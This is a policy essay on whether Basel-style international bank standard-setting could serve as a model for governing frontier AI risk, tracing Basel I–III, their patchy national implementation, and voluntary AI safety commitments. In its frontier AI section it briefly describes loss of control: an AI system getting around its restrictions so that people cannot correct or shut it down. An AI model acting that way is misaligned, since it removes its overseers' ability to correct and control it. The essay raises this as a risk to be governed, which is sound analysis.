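# Basel-style financial standard-setting as a model for governing systemic AI risk

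## The Basel bodies and the case for copying them

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that writes minimum standards for banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together a wider set of national financial authorities, including finance ministries, and looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole. Both have their staff at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel, Switzerland, owned by central banks. Neither can order a state to do anything, but governments write the Committee's standards into their own law. The Committee says its first capital accord spread to virtually every country with active international banks.

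Some people want to govern advanced AI in a similar way. Pablo Hernández de Cos, then the Committee's chair, suggested that AI policy could draw on financial regulators' experience (reported in Prakash, *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation*, 2024). At the G7 summit of June 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked for a US-led standards body for AI. Brookings urged governments to agree on condition that the standards be enforceable, citing the Basel Committee as a precedent (*G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*, 2026). Whether the precedent fits depends partly on what bank regulators are trying to prevent.

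### How a bank fails

Banks lend mostly other people's money. If a bank has lent 100 million, depositors and other creditors might have supplied 92 million and the owners 8 million. The owners' 8 million is the bank's capital, the share of its funding that nobody can demand back. It is not cash in a vault. If borrowers default on 5 million of loans, the owners lose 5 million and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers default on 10 million, the capital is gone and the bank is insolvent, because it owes 2 million more than it owns.

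A solvent bank can fail too. Depositors can withdraw their money at any time, but loans are repaid over years. If enough depositors withdraw at once, the bank has to sell loans quickly at poor prices or stop paying. Depositors know this, so anyone who hears a bad rumour has good reason to withdraw before the others do, even if the rumour is false. Capital helps only indirectly, by giving depositors less cause to worry.

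Bank owners tend to prefer less capital because it raises their return on a given profit. A profit of 1 million is a 12.5% return on 8 million of capital, but a 25% return on 4 million. Less capital also shifts more of a large loss onto depositors, other banks and often the taxpayer, which is the basic case for a legal minimum. Regulators state the minimum as a capital ratio, which is capital divided by risk-weighted assets. Risk-weighted assets are the sum of the bank's assets after each is multiplied by a percentage that reflects its riskiness.

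A bank in one country can worry a supervisor in another because banks owe one another large sums every day, and each pays on the assumption that the others will pay too. In 1974 a fairly small bank showed what happens when that assumption is wrong.

### Herstatt and the founding of the Committee

Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank and the 35th largest in West Germany, lost about DM470 million betting on the dollar's exchange rate, against capital of DM44 million. The German supervisor withdrew its licence on 26 June 1974, after banks in Germany had closed for the day but while those in New York were still open. Several banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks and were waiting for the dollars they had bought. The dollars did not arrive, and those banks stood to lose everything they had paid. American Banker (2011) put the losses at about $620 million, for banks from New York to Singapore.

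*BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (Norman, 2015) uses Bank of England files to show that the failure disrupted payments as well as causing losses. New York banks began to hold back outgoing payments until the relevant accounts had enough money in them. Because many banks were waiting for others to pay first, clearing (the daily process in which banks settle what they owe one another) nearly stopped, and on two or three consecutive days it ran until one in the morning. On 1 July the New York Clearing House, the banks' own association, allowed its members to recall a payment until the following morning. This kept payments moving in New York but left foreign banks uncertain, because a bank that received dollars could not be sure until the next day that it would keep them.

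The effects reached London within weeks. The clearing banks there refused sterling payments that continental banks had made conditional on money arriving in New York. Schroders, a merchant bank, told the Bank of England in mid-July that raising six-month deposits, which used to take five minutes, now took half a day. Another merchant bank, Charterhouse Japhet, could get no currency quotations in Switzerland.

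Each bank that delayed a payment was sensibly protecting itself, but together the banks nearly jammed the system they all relied on. Better payment technology has since removed much of the original risk in currency trades, but banks are still tempted to delay payments. Norman points to delays in Britain's main large-value payment system in October 2008, in the days before the government rescued the Royal Bank of Scotland.

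Franklin National Bank, in the United States, also failed in 1974. That December the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a club of rich industrial countries, set up a Committee on Banking Regulations and Supervisory Practices. It first met in February 1975 and took its present name in 1990. According to Charles Goodhart, the economist who wrote the history of its early years, the governors worried most about the Herstatt collapse, the turmoil in currency markets and whether international capital flows could last. They were less concerned with how to divide the work between a bank's home supervisor and the supervisors of countries where it had branches, yet this was the subject of the Committee's first notable product, the Concordat of 1975.

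Accounts of the Committee often get its dates wrong, which matters for the analogy. The 1930 date is the founding of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which began as a bank for handling German reparations, according to its *Timeline*. The Committee took thirteen and a half years from its founding to issue its first capital standard. By 2008 it had existed for 34 years, and the standards it completed by the end of 2010 revised its own earlier work. Brookings mistakenly says the G7 created the Committee after the 2008 crisis, which would make the precedent very encouraging because a new body would have produced a full set of standards in about two years.

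### Three accords

The capital standards come in three generations:

- **Basel I (July 1988)** set a minimum of 8% capital against risk-weighted assets, which banks had to meet by the end of 1992.
- **Basel II (June 2004)** tied the requirement more closely to each bank's actual risks, and added supervisory review and public disclosure.
- **Basel III (December 2010, completed in 2017)** demanded more and better capital, added liquidity rules and a cap on total leverage, and limited how far banks can lower their requirements with their own risk models.

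The model's best-known failure is that it did not prevent the financial crisis of 2007–09, which began when Basel II was the current accord. The Basel Committee concedes that banks entered the crisis with too much leverage and too little liquidity, and that at its peak many people stopped believing the capital ratios that banks reported. Countries had adopted Basel II on different timetables, so the crisis is not a clean test of that accord. But it is a fair test of the whole arrangement, which had been running for three decades and was meant to prevent this kind of crisis.

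### The 2008 crisis and the FSB

Governments reacted by enlarging the arrangement. They built on the Financial Stability Forum, which the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 had founded in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, on the advice of Hans Tietmeyer, the president of Germany's central bank. According to the Financial Stability Board's *History of the FSB*, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India, Brazil and other large emerging economies, called on the Forum in November 2008 to take in more members. In April 2009 they replaced it with the FSB. They endorsed its charter at their Pittsburgh summit that September (Financial Stability Board 2009).

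The Committee expanded its membership in the same months. Until then its members came from thirteen countries, all rich and most European. In March the Basel Committee (2009) invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico and Russia, and its chairman tied the step to the G20's call for standard-setters to review their membership. In June it invited the remaining G20 countries (Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey), along with Hong Kong and Singapore. These invitations doubled the membership in about three months. Other countries had already written the Committee's main rules when China joined.

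### Who sits at the table

The Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* lists 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, plus eight observers. The United States has four seats: the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and two other bank regulators. China has its central bank and its financial regulator. Russia's central bank is still listed, but the BIS has suspended its access to meetings.

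The Basel Committee's *Charter* gives it no supranational authority, and its decisions have no legal force. It decides by consensus, usually at three meetings a year. Members promise to implement the standards at home by an agreed date and to let other members review the result, but they may adopt stricter rules. Their representatives are senior officials with the authority to commit their institutions. For major decisions, the Committee seeks the endorsement of the Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision, which consists mostly of those officials' superiors. The same group appoints the Committee's chair, currently Erik Thedéen of Sweden.

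The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has a broader membership than the Basel Committee but no more legal power. The *FSB Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists 70 member institutions from 25 jurisdictions and 10 international organisations and standard-setting bodies, including the Basel Committee. The FSB's Plenary, which includes all members, decides by consensus without voting. Finance ministries are members, so elected governments take part directly. The Basel Committee includes only central banks and supervisors, many of which have some legal independence from the government of the day.

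The FSB and the Basel Committee both operate with few resources. The FSB had an average of 38 staff in the year to March 2026 and cost 15.2 million Swiss francs, nearly all of which the BIS paid. The Committee's secretariat consists mostly of people on loan from member institutions for a few years. Their small size is part of the model's appeal, but it's a bit misleading. The secretariats can stay small because each member country already pays for a large corps of bank examiners with legal powers to demand documents, impose limits and close a bank, as happened to Herstatt. The Basel bodies coordinate that existing workforce and didn't have to create it.

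### Frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are only a handful, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well across a huge range of tasks. The weights are a computer file, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that publishes its weights can't recall them.

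The argument for international standards is mainly about two kinds of harm, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that a person uses a model to do damage they could not otherwise do, such as breaking into computer networks or working out how to make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its developers and users did not intend, and people cannot correct it or shut it down in time. This can happen without anyone intending harm if the system is capable enough to get around its restrictions and its training leads it to try.

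Neither harm has to pass through the developer's accounts, which weakens the comparison with banking. A bank that endangers others usually does so by losing money, whereas a developer can be in excellent financial health while a criminal uses its model to attack a hospital. Capital also absorbs losses after they happen, and it is not obvious what would do the same for AI. Shared standards might instead cover what a developer must do beforehand: which dangerous abilities it tests for, how it guards the weights, and when it has to hold a model back. People call some of these dangers systemic risks, a term with several competing meanings in AI but a fairly settled one in finance: trouble that spreads until the whole system stops working.

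AI's closest equivalents to bank supervisors are the AI security institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Britain founded the first in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institutes employ people who understand the technology, but they don't license companies as bank supervisors do, and they generally don't write binding rules. If they formed a Basel-style committee, its members would know the subject well but have little power to commit their countries to anything.

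### The middle model

The least ambitious international rules for AI would only keep countries' regulations and technical formats compatible so that products can cross borders. Brookings mentions an industry example of compatibility, the Model Context Protocol, which is a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. The protocol is useful, but it doesn't address whether a model is too dangerous to release. The most ambitious rules would be set by a binding treaty under which states let international inspectors into their facilities, as most countries do for nuclear material under the International Atomic Energy Agency.

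The Basel arrangement is a middle model between the two. Countries agree on a common minimum for how safe a firm has to be, as well as on formats. National authorities then write the minimum into law and enforce it, while officials from other countries check their work. There is no court and no treaty to ratify, so the Committee can revise a standard without renegotiating a treaty. That should appeal to regulators of a technology that changes every few months.

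The case for copying the Basel arrangement is that it works tolerably well for banks and frontier AI resembles banking in the ways that matter, so it would work tolerably well for frontier AI too. This argument depends on seven premises, some more important than others. For example, the model would still work with weak peer review, though less well, but even a faithful copy would fail if the danger developed much faster than the Committee acts.

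1. **Soft law is followed.** States put agreed standards into their own law although nothing legally obliges them to, and they would do the same with standards for AI.
2. **States want equal competition.** A government will accept costs for its own firms if foreign rivals bear similar ones, and this motive is strong enough in AI to bring the leading countries to an agreement.
3. **Risk can be measured in common.** Banking has the capital ratio. AI would need some test or quantity that means roughly the same thing in every country and that developers cannot easily game.
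4. **Peers can check rules.** Officials from other countries can tell whether a national rule matches the standard, and governments correct the gaps that they find.
5. **Supervisors can share a firm.** The authorities of several countries can oversee one developer together, which means passing one another confidential information about it.
6. **Rivals can take part.** The United States and China both sit on the Basel Committee. They would have to be willing to do something similar for a technology that each regards as a source of military power.
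7. **The risk tolerates this pace and these failures.** The Committee needed more than thirteen years to produce a capital standard, and a global crisis broke out under the next one. Banking survived to write a third. The argument assumes that a serious failure in frontier AI would also leave people the time and the means to try again.

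## Soft law that states write into their own rules

The Basel Committee's standards are soft law, meaning rules that officials from several countries agree on and expect one another to put into national law, although no international law obliges them to. Soft law can still be precise and strict. The Basel standards run to well over a thousand pages, many of them full of formulas.

Unlike Basel standards, a treaty is binding under international law. States often accept one only after a parliamentary vote, and a state that breaks it is legally responsible to the others. Technical standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, come from standards bodies and industry experts, and companies usually decide for themselves whether to use them. A company pledge is a firm's promise about its own conduct, which the firm can usually change when it likes. The Basel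 Committee directs its standards at public authorities, which can force banks to comply. People who want to copy Basel for AI usually want this kind of enforcement, but much of what passes for soft law in AI doesn't include it.

Although the Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force, its members commit in the charter to "implement and apply" its standards on time. A member that can't copy a standard word for word should aim for the closest equivalent its legal system allows. This commitment covers only standards, not the Committee's guidelines, which fill in detail, or its descriptions of sound practice, which it merely encourages members to compare with their own.

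In some countries, the officials who promise the Basel Committee that they will adopt its standards can write the rules themselves. In the EU, the European Parliament and the member states' ministers must approve the main rules, and neither body has made that promise. In the United States, the regulators write the rules, but Congress oversees the regulators and can overturn their rules.

### The last part of Basel III

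The package that the Committee's oversight body endorsed on 7 December 2017 is a good test of whether states follow soft law, because it was contentious and governments have had nine years to act on it. Large banks could use their own risk models to calculate their risk-weighted assets, and two banks with similar loans could report very different totals. The package was meant to fix this problem. The Committee published its first proposals in December 2014 and more drafts over the next fifteen months. It must consult the public on Basel standards, normally for 90 days per draft.

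The hardest issue was the output floor, which limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own model. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the regulators' standard formulas and €60 billion under its own model. With a 72.5% floor, it must use at least €72.5 billion, which raises its required capital at the basic 8% minimum from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. Several European governments resisted a high floor because their banks relied heavily on models. American Banker's *Global regulators agree on capital ‘floor’ for remaining Basel rules* describes almost two years of often tense negotiation before the deal.

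According to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017), the package also rewrote the standard formulas for credit risk and operational risk (losses from causes such as fraud and failed systems) and added a leverage requirement for the largest banks. It was to take effect on 1 January 2022 and phase in over five years. The Committee postponed its new rules on market risk (losses on the securities and derivatives that a bank trades) from 2019 to the same date. ABF Journal reported that US regulators announced their support for the deal. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the oversight body delayed the start to 1 January 2023.

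| | First draft of national rules | Start of most of the package | Start of the market-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date agreed in Basel | | 1 January 2022, then 1 January 2023 | The same |
| EU | October 2021 | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2027, with relief to the end of 2029 |
| UK | November 2022 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, later for banks' own models |
| US | July 2023, replaced March 2026 | No date in the 2026 draft | No date in the 2026 draft |

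The EU was two years late with most of the package and has stretched out the rest. Agence Europe's *Commission submits reform faithful to Basel III agreement* sets out the European Commission's original plan, under which the output floor would begin at 50% in 2025 and reach 72.5% only in 2030. The Commission twice postponed the market-risk rules by a year, and by June 2025 it had no legal power to postpone them again. So in June 2026 it adopted a regulation that lets the rules start in January 2027 but adds a multiplier to cancel out their effect on capital. AFME (2026), a trade association for banks in Europe's capital markets, welcomed the multiplier and noted that it would offset any increase until the end of 2029. The Parliament and the Council were still scrutinising the regulation in August, when the EBA (2026), the EU's banking regulator, published advice on the change.

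The European Commission temporarily adjusted its Basel III market risk rules because other countries were late in applying theirs. *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III market risk rules* refers to "competitive distortions" for EU banks whose rivals in major jurisdictions did not yet face the same rules. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, took a similar view. It first planned to start applying its Basel rules in January 2025, postponed more than once, and in January 2025 moved the date to 1 January 2027 to see what the United States would do.

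US regulators did not publish their first draft until July 2023, when the rules should already have been in force. Banks fought it unusually hard, including with television advertisements. The regulators estimated that the draft would raise the affected banks' capital requirements by 16%, a figure repeated in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) puts the increase at 9%. The regulators never finalised the draft.

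They tried again on 19 March 2026 with a draft that contained no implementation deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*). The Fed scheduled the vote for 10 December (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

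The new draft would raise required capital at the largest US banks by only 1.6%. According to the Congressional Research Service, three other recent rule changes would more than offset this increase, leaving those banks' required capital about 6% lower than before. So the United States may finally adopt the Basel formulas while requiring less capital overall. That isn't necessarily a breach, because Basel standards are minimums and some US requirements were well above them. But it's an odd result for a reform that the Committee's members meant to make banks safer.

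Most other members have done better. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that by the end of September 2025 the output floor and the new credit-risk and operational-risk rules were in effect in around 80% of the 27 member jurisdictions it counts, and the market-risk rules in nearly 40%. Australia applied most of the package in January 2023, on the revised date. Canada also began in 2023, but in February 2025 its supervisor held the output floor at 67.5% until further notice. In March 2026 the oversight body announced that all the remaining members had told it how they planned to implement the rules.

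On this evidence, states do follow soft law, though late and with exceptions they choose. Eight in ten members imposed a costly and unpopular reform on their banks without any legal duty, an impressive record for a committee with no powers. But the United States, home to several of the world's largest banks, delayed the reform, and two other big financial centres used its delay as a reason for their own.

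### Why governments comply

Scholars disagree mainly about what pressures a government to impose costs on its own banks to satisfy a rule that nobody can enforce.

Beth Simmons argues in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001) that the dominant financial centre, above all the United States, regulates first, and that the outcome then depends largely on whether other countries gain or lose by copying it. They tend to gain by copying bank capital rules, because a bank that meets a recognised standard looks safer to the institutions that lend to it. But they tend to lose by copying rules against money laundering, because a lax country can profit from the money that stricter ones turn away, so the large centres have to apply political pressure.

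Daniel Drezner gives power an even larger role. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), he argues that the governments with the largest home markets, the United States and the EU, effectively decide which global rules exist. If they agree, smaller countries follow because they need access to those markets. If they don't, an international body can do little about it. On this view, the Basel Committee is useful mostly as a place for powerful governments to settle the details of a bargain.

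Market access can press countries to adopt the Basel accords. A foreign bank that wants the broader powers of a US financial holding company has to be well capitalised, and the simplest way to show this is with ratios calculated under home rules that follow Basel. A country that rejects Basel therefore makes it harder for its banks to obtain those powers.

Chris Brummer is more optimistic about soft law itself. In *Soft Law and the Global Financial System* (2012), he argues that it is more binding than it looks because states face several kinds of pressure to comply. Regulators who meet year after year care what their counterparts think of them, and Committee members also grade one another's rules. Investors may charge more to lend where regulation looks weak. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank assess countries' financial systems, and the IMF can require a borrower to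 reform its bank supervision as a condition of a loan.

These assessments are a weaker reason to adopt Basel III than they may seem. The assessors judge a country against the Committee's Core Principles, which set out more general requirements for competent supervision, such as independence and the power to close a failing bank. A country outside the Committee can comply with the Core Principles without adopting Basel II or Basel III.

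Pierre-Hugues Verdier doubts that any of this is enough when a standard costs an influential domestic industry a lot of money. In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), he points out that regulators can cooperate well when everyone benefits from having the same rule. But they answer to politicians and interest groups at home, and their foreign colleagues have no means of holding them to such a costly standard.

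The 2017 package fits Verdier's and Drezner's accounts better than Brummer's. US regulators had strong reputational reasons to carry out a deal they had helped negotiate, yet they took more than eight years to come close to doing so. In December 2025 nearly all the Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee urged the regulators to write the rules without harming credit or growth, and their approval matters more to a US regulator than a foreign colleague's. Market pressure didn't help much either. Under Simmons's mechanism, lenders should favour banks subject to the newer rules, but European officials worried that US banks were gaining an advantage by not having them.

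Still, power doesn't explain everything. Australia adopted the package on time, when the United States had not yet published a draft. The pressures Brummer describes are probably strong enough to move a regulator who already thinks the rule is sensible, but too weak to overcome a determined industry.

### Countries without a seat

Around 100 jurisdictions outside the Committee have also adopted at least some of its standards, even though they had no say in writing them and many have hardly any international banks. *The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), a set of case studies edited by Emily Jones, examines why.

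Making banks safer is only part of why states adopt Basel standards. Politicians in countries such as Rwanda and Kenya use the standards to show foreign investors that their country is a serious place to do business. Regulators who train and attend conferences with foreign colleagues come to see the latest accord as best practice. A local bank that wants to expand abroad may support the rules because the foreign supervisor will ask about them. The IMF and the World Bank also encourage adoption through their advice, including in the West African Economic and Monetary Union, where eight countries share a central bank.

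Adoption is very selective. Most of these countries use the simpler standard formulas and skip the parts that let banks build their own models, which few of their supervisors could check. This is often wise. Ethiopia, whose government kept foreign banks out for decades and used domestic ones to finance its development plans, saw little reason to go beyond the older and simpler rules. Angola is a less healthy case because it adopted standards largely to reassure foreign banks and investors, and enforced them weakly. Andrew Walter's *Governing Finance* (2008), on East Asia after the 1990s crisis, described the same pattern and called it mock compliance.

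A count of adopting countries therefore overstates how much the standards change what banks do. The same would apply to AI, since a government could pass a frontier AI law to look modern but employ nobody who can tell whether a developer's safety tests are any good.

### What AI has so far

AI developers made their best-known international commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how it would test for severe risks and at what level it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

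By March 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The twelve included most of the leading American developers but not Zhipu AI or France's Mistral. The deadline clearly had some effect, since Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the ten days before the summit. xAI's document was only a draft, which the company said it would finalise within three months, but it took about six.

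A company can easily publish a framework, but its more substantive promises are harder to check. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the accompanying safety information until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. No one was responsible for deciding who was right, and the commitments were worded loosely enough for both sides to have a case.

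The Hiroshima framework is based on a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in October 2023 for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions, such as testing models before release and reporting incidents. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, opened the framework, in which developers answer a common list of questions about how they apply the code. It published the first reports that April, from 20 organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft filed, along with Japanese telecoms companies and some very small firms. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers did not.

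The Hiroshima reports are useful because they let the public compare companies' answers. But the OECD doesn't audit them, so a company with a good communications team may produce a well-written report even if its safety team is weak.

Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Hiroshima code is soft law in the way that Basel is. The Seoul commitments are company pledges that governments helped arrange. The Hiroshima code is an agreement between governments, but it is addressed to companies, and no G7 member promised to turn it into domestic law by a certain date. If a bank ignores a Basel rule that its country has adopted, its supervisor can stop it paying dividends, whereas the only consequence for a developer that never files a Hiroshima report is that the report is missing from a website.

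### Which pressures carry over

Market pressure looks weak for AI. A bank's creditors care about its capital because they lose money if it fails. A developer's customers care whether the model works and keeps their data private, but they have little reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using it to design a pathogen, and some would prefer fewer restrictions. In Simmons's terms, AI misuse has more in common with money laundering than with bank capital, because a country with lax rules may attract business while other countries suffer much of the harm.

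If business incentives aren't enough to spread safety standards, sanctions may help. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has no more legal authority than the Basel Committee. But it publishes lists of countries with serious failings, and banks elsewhere then treat transactions with those countries more cautiously. This soft law carries a sanction, which works because the big financial centres support it. For AI, the equivalent might be to restrict a listed country's access to advanced chips or cloud computing, which would require a level of agreement among the leading powers that doesn't exist now.

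Reputation already has some effect, as the rush to publish before the Paris summit showed. It mostly affects companies that sell to large businesses or recruit researchers who worry about safety, and it affects governments less. AI security institutes meet and run tests together, but their officials have not promised one another to change their countries' laws, so a country that does nothing breaks no promise. AI also has no counterpart to the IMF, which can examine a country's supervisors and attach conditions to a loan.

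Conditions on market entry are the most promising form of pressure. The EU's AI Act applies to developers anywhere that put their models on the EU market, and few large companies would give up that many customers. Such conditions work less well for models with published weights, because people in Europe can use them without the developer having an office, a contract or a bank account there.

Whether a standard spreads therefore depends on the large centres. If Drezner is right, a standard that the United States and China both supported would spread quickly, because nearly all frontier developers are based there. Even a modest standard would struggle if either country refused it. Banking got its first accord partly because the dominant financial power wanted one.

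### Preparation for law, or a substitute for it

On the hopeful view, soft law prepares the way for hard law. Officials try out a rule and find its flaws, companies build the teams to comply with it, and legislators can then make it compulsory without starting from nothing. In banking, for example, the European Community had written a capital ratio similar to Basel I's into a directive binding on its member states by the end of 1989, the year after the accord. *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021) traces how supervisory colleges, the groups of authorities that jointly oversee a cross-border bank, also went from an informal practice to a legal requirement in the EU.

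AI has an example too in California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, sixteen months after the Seoul summit. The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Several of these developers already had such frameworks, so they could not easily argue that writing one was an unreasonable burden. The Seoul commitments don't deserve all the credit, since some developers had frameworks before the summit, but the law is much easier to imagine after two years of voluntary practice.

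Sceptics argue that soft law gives governments and companies an excuse to wait. A government can point to a summit declaration as proof of action, and companies can say that legislation is premature while a voluntary scheme is under way. The final Basel III rules give this view some support. For more than eight years, US officials could truthfully say that they intended to implement them. The Committee had no way to penalise the delay, and its oversight body mostly repeated that it expected full implementation as soon as possible.

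Hard law doesn't reliably prevent delay, because treaties can wait decades for enough countries to ratify them. It seems to matter more whether a domestic regulator has the authority and the duty to write the rule. Bank regulators had both, and even the slowest of them eventually produced a draft. For frontier AI, California had to pass a statute before anyone there had a framework to enforce, and most countries have no such statute.

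With regulators in place, governments and developers would still fear acting alone. The EU softened its market-risk rules because other countries were late to adopt theirs, and developers have reserved the right to do something similar. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

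## Competitive equality as the motive for common rules

The fear of acting alone, which delayed the last part of Basel III, was also the main reason the Committee produced its first accord. Bankers and politicians usually call the remedy a level playing field. A more exact term is competitive equality, the aim of having firms in different countries bear similar regulatory costs.

Competitive equality is a different motive from safety. A government that cared only about safety would raise its banks' capital requirements whatever other countries did, while one that cared only about equality would accept a common minimum of 2%, or no minimum anywhere. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review of the accord's first ten years that the Committee commissioned, reports that the Committee had both aims in 1988. Equality mattered politically because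 it answered the banks' best argument against stricter capital rules, which was that they would lose business to foreign competitors with looser ones. People who want common rules for AI hope that they would answer the same argument from developers.

### The value of thin capital

Holding less capital can help a bank win customers, and it also raises the return to the bank's owners. If two banks each earn 600,000 a year on 100 million of assets, or 0.6%, the one with 3 million of capital returns 20% to its owners and the one with 6 million returns 10%.

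If the owners of the thinly capitalised bank will accept a 10% return, it needs to earn only 300,000, so it can charge borrowers 0.3 percentage points less than the other bank. That's a lot on loans to large companies and governments, where margins are small. Tamura's study of Japan's part in the accord, *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (2005), explains how Japanese banks could have undercut American ones this way, but leaves open whether the Japanese banks set their prices by the return on capital.

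The example is a little too simple, because the owners of a thinly capitalised bank lose everything sooner and so should demand more than 10%. But if they and the bank's creditors expect the government to rescue it, they will demand less than the risk justifies, and the bank keeps some of its advantage.

### From the debt crisis to the accord

Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not service its foreign debts, and other Latin American countries soon had the same trouble. The nine largest American banks had lent the equivalent of 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. A loss of about 70% on those loans would have wiped out the nine banks' combined capital.

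The US government wanted the IMF to lend to the debtor countries so that they could keep paying the banks. Congress agreed to pay the American share of $8.4 billion, but in return demanded stricter regulation of the banks whose loans it was helping to save.

The result was the International Lending Supervision Act of November 1983. Under its capital provisions, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, regulators must set minimum levels of capital and can order a bank to meet them. The chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary must also encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks' capital. Oatley links the higher American requirements to the completion of an international agreement. That may be right politically, but the statute doesn't make the regulators' duty to set minimums conditional on such an agreement.

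American bankers told Congress that they would lose business to foreign banks if capital requirements rose at home. Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, partly agreed. He said that carrying more capital "is a cost" and that it was hard to get banks to accept it when they believed their competitors had an advantage.

The competitors they had in mind were mostly Japanese. According to Tamura, Japanese banks' share of international bank assets rose from 5% in 1980 to 38% in 1988. By the end of 1987 they had 13% of the US market for business loans, up from less than 1% ten years earlier. Thin capital was only one cause of this growth. Japan also had low interest rates, a strong yen and manufacturers whose banks followed them abroad, but thin capital was the cause American bankers could most easily call unfair.

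Japan's finance ministry did not defend thin capital as a national strategy. In 1986 it had asked banks to hold capital of at least 4% of their assets, but it had no power to punish those that fell short, and in March 1987 all thirteen of the big commercial banks were below that level. How thin their capital was depended a good deal on the definition used. The same banks had roughly 9% to 11% under a second formula, which used risk-weighted assets and counted as capital 70% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings (the rise in the shares' value since the banks bought them).

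In January 1986 the US regulators proposed a risk-weighted capital rule for American banks alone, and the banks objected as before. Talks in Basel were moving slowly, so the regulators turned to the Bank of England. The Bank was interested because Japanese banks were taking business in London too and because it disliked the capital standard then emerging in the European Community. William Taylor of the Federal Reserve and Brian Quinn of the Bank of England began negotiating that autumn, and their institutions announced a joint standard in January 1987.

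Other countries were formally free to ignore the agreement, but an international bank could hardly do without New York and London. Japanese bankers took the agreement as a threat to shut them out of both, and thought its real purpose was to slow them down. They complained loudly and then, according to Tamura, began negotiating for better terms.

The Japanese most wanted concessions on unrealised gains, which the Americans and British had left out of their definition of capital. In June 1987 the Japanese ministry showed a visiting American delegation that the joint formula made Japanese banks look extremely weak, although the rating agency Moody's gave nine of them its top grade. Among the large American banks in the comparison, only J.P. Morgan had that grade. The argument worked, and in September officials of the three countries met in London and agreed that banks could count 45% of their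 unrealised gains, though only towards the less demanding half of the requirement.

The Committee published a proposal in December 1987 and the final accord in July 1988. The accord's minimum of 8% had no deep basis. Peter Cooke, the chairman at the time, recalled that the Committee had set it "by the seat of the pants". It was roughly what the better-capitalised banks already held.

### A solution or a transfer

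Scholars have argued for decades about whether the accord solved a problem that all its members shared. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, thinks it largely did. Each government wants safe banks but also wants its banks to win international business, so it is tempted to loosen its rules to give them a cost advantage. If every government does this, all their banks become weaker and none keeps the advantage. Kapstein argues that regulators escaped this dilemma because they had come to understand the risks in similar ways, markets were changing, and the United States and Britain led.

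*Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors 1998) rejects the idea of joint gains. American politicians wanted to tighten regulation without making their own banks pay for it, so they sought to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. Japan agreed because the United States used the importance of its financial market to take away the option of carrying on as before, not because Japan expected to benefit.

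According to Tamura, who interviewed Japanese officials, Japan's banks would have refused higher capital requirements if the country could have carried on as before. The finance ministry wanted higher capital anyway but had repeatedly failed to get the banks to accept it, so foreign pressure was useful to it. Its officials warned bankers privately that Basel might produce very severe terms, which encouraged the banks to raise money early. In 1992 the ministry obtained a law that gave capital requirements a statutory basis, which it had never managed on its own.

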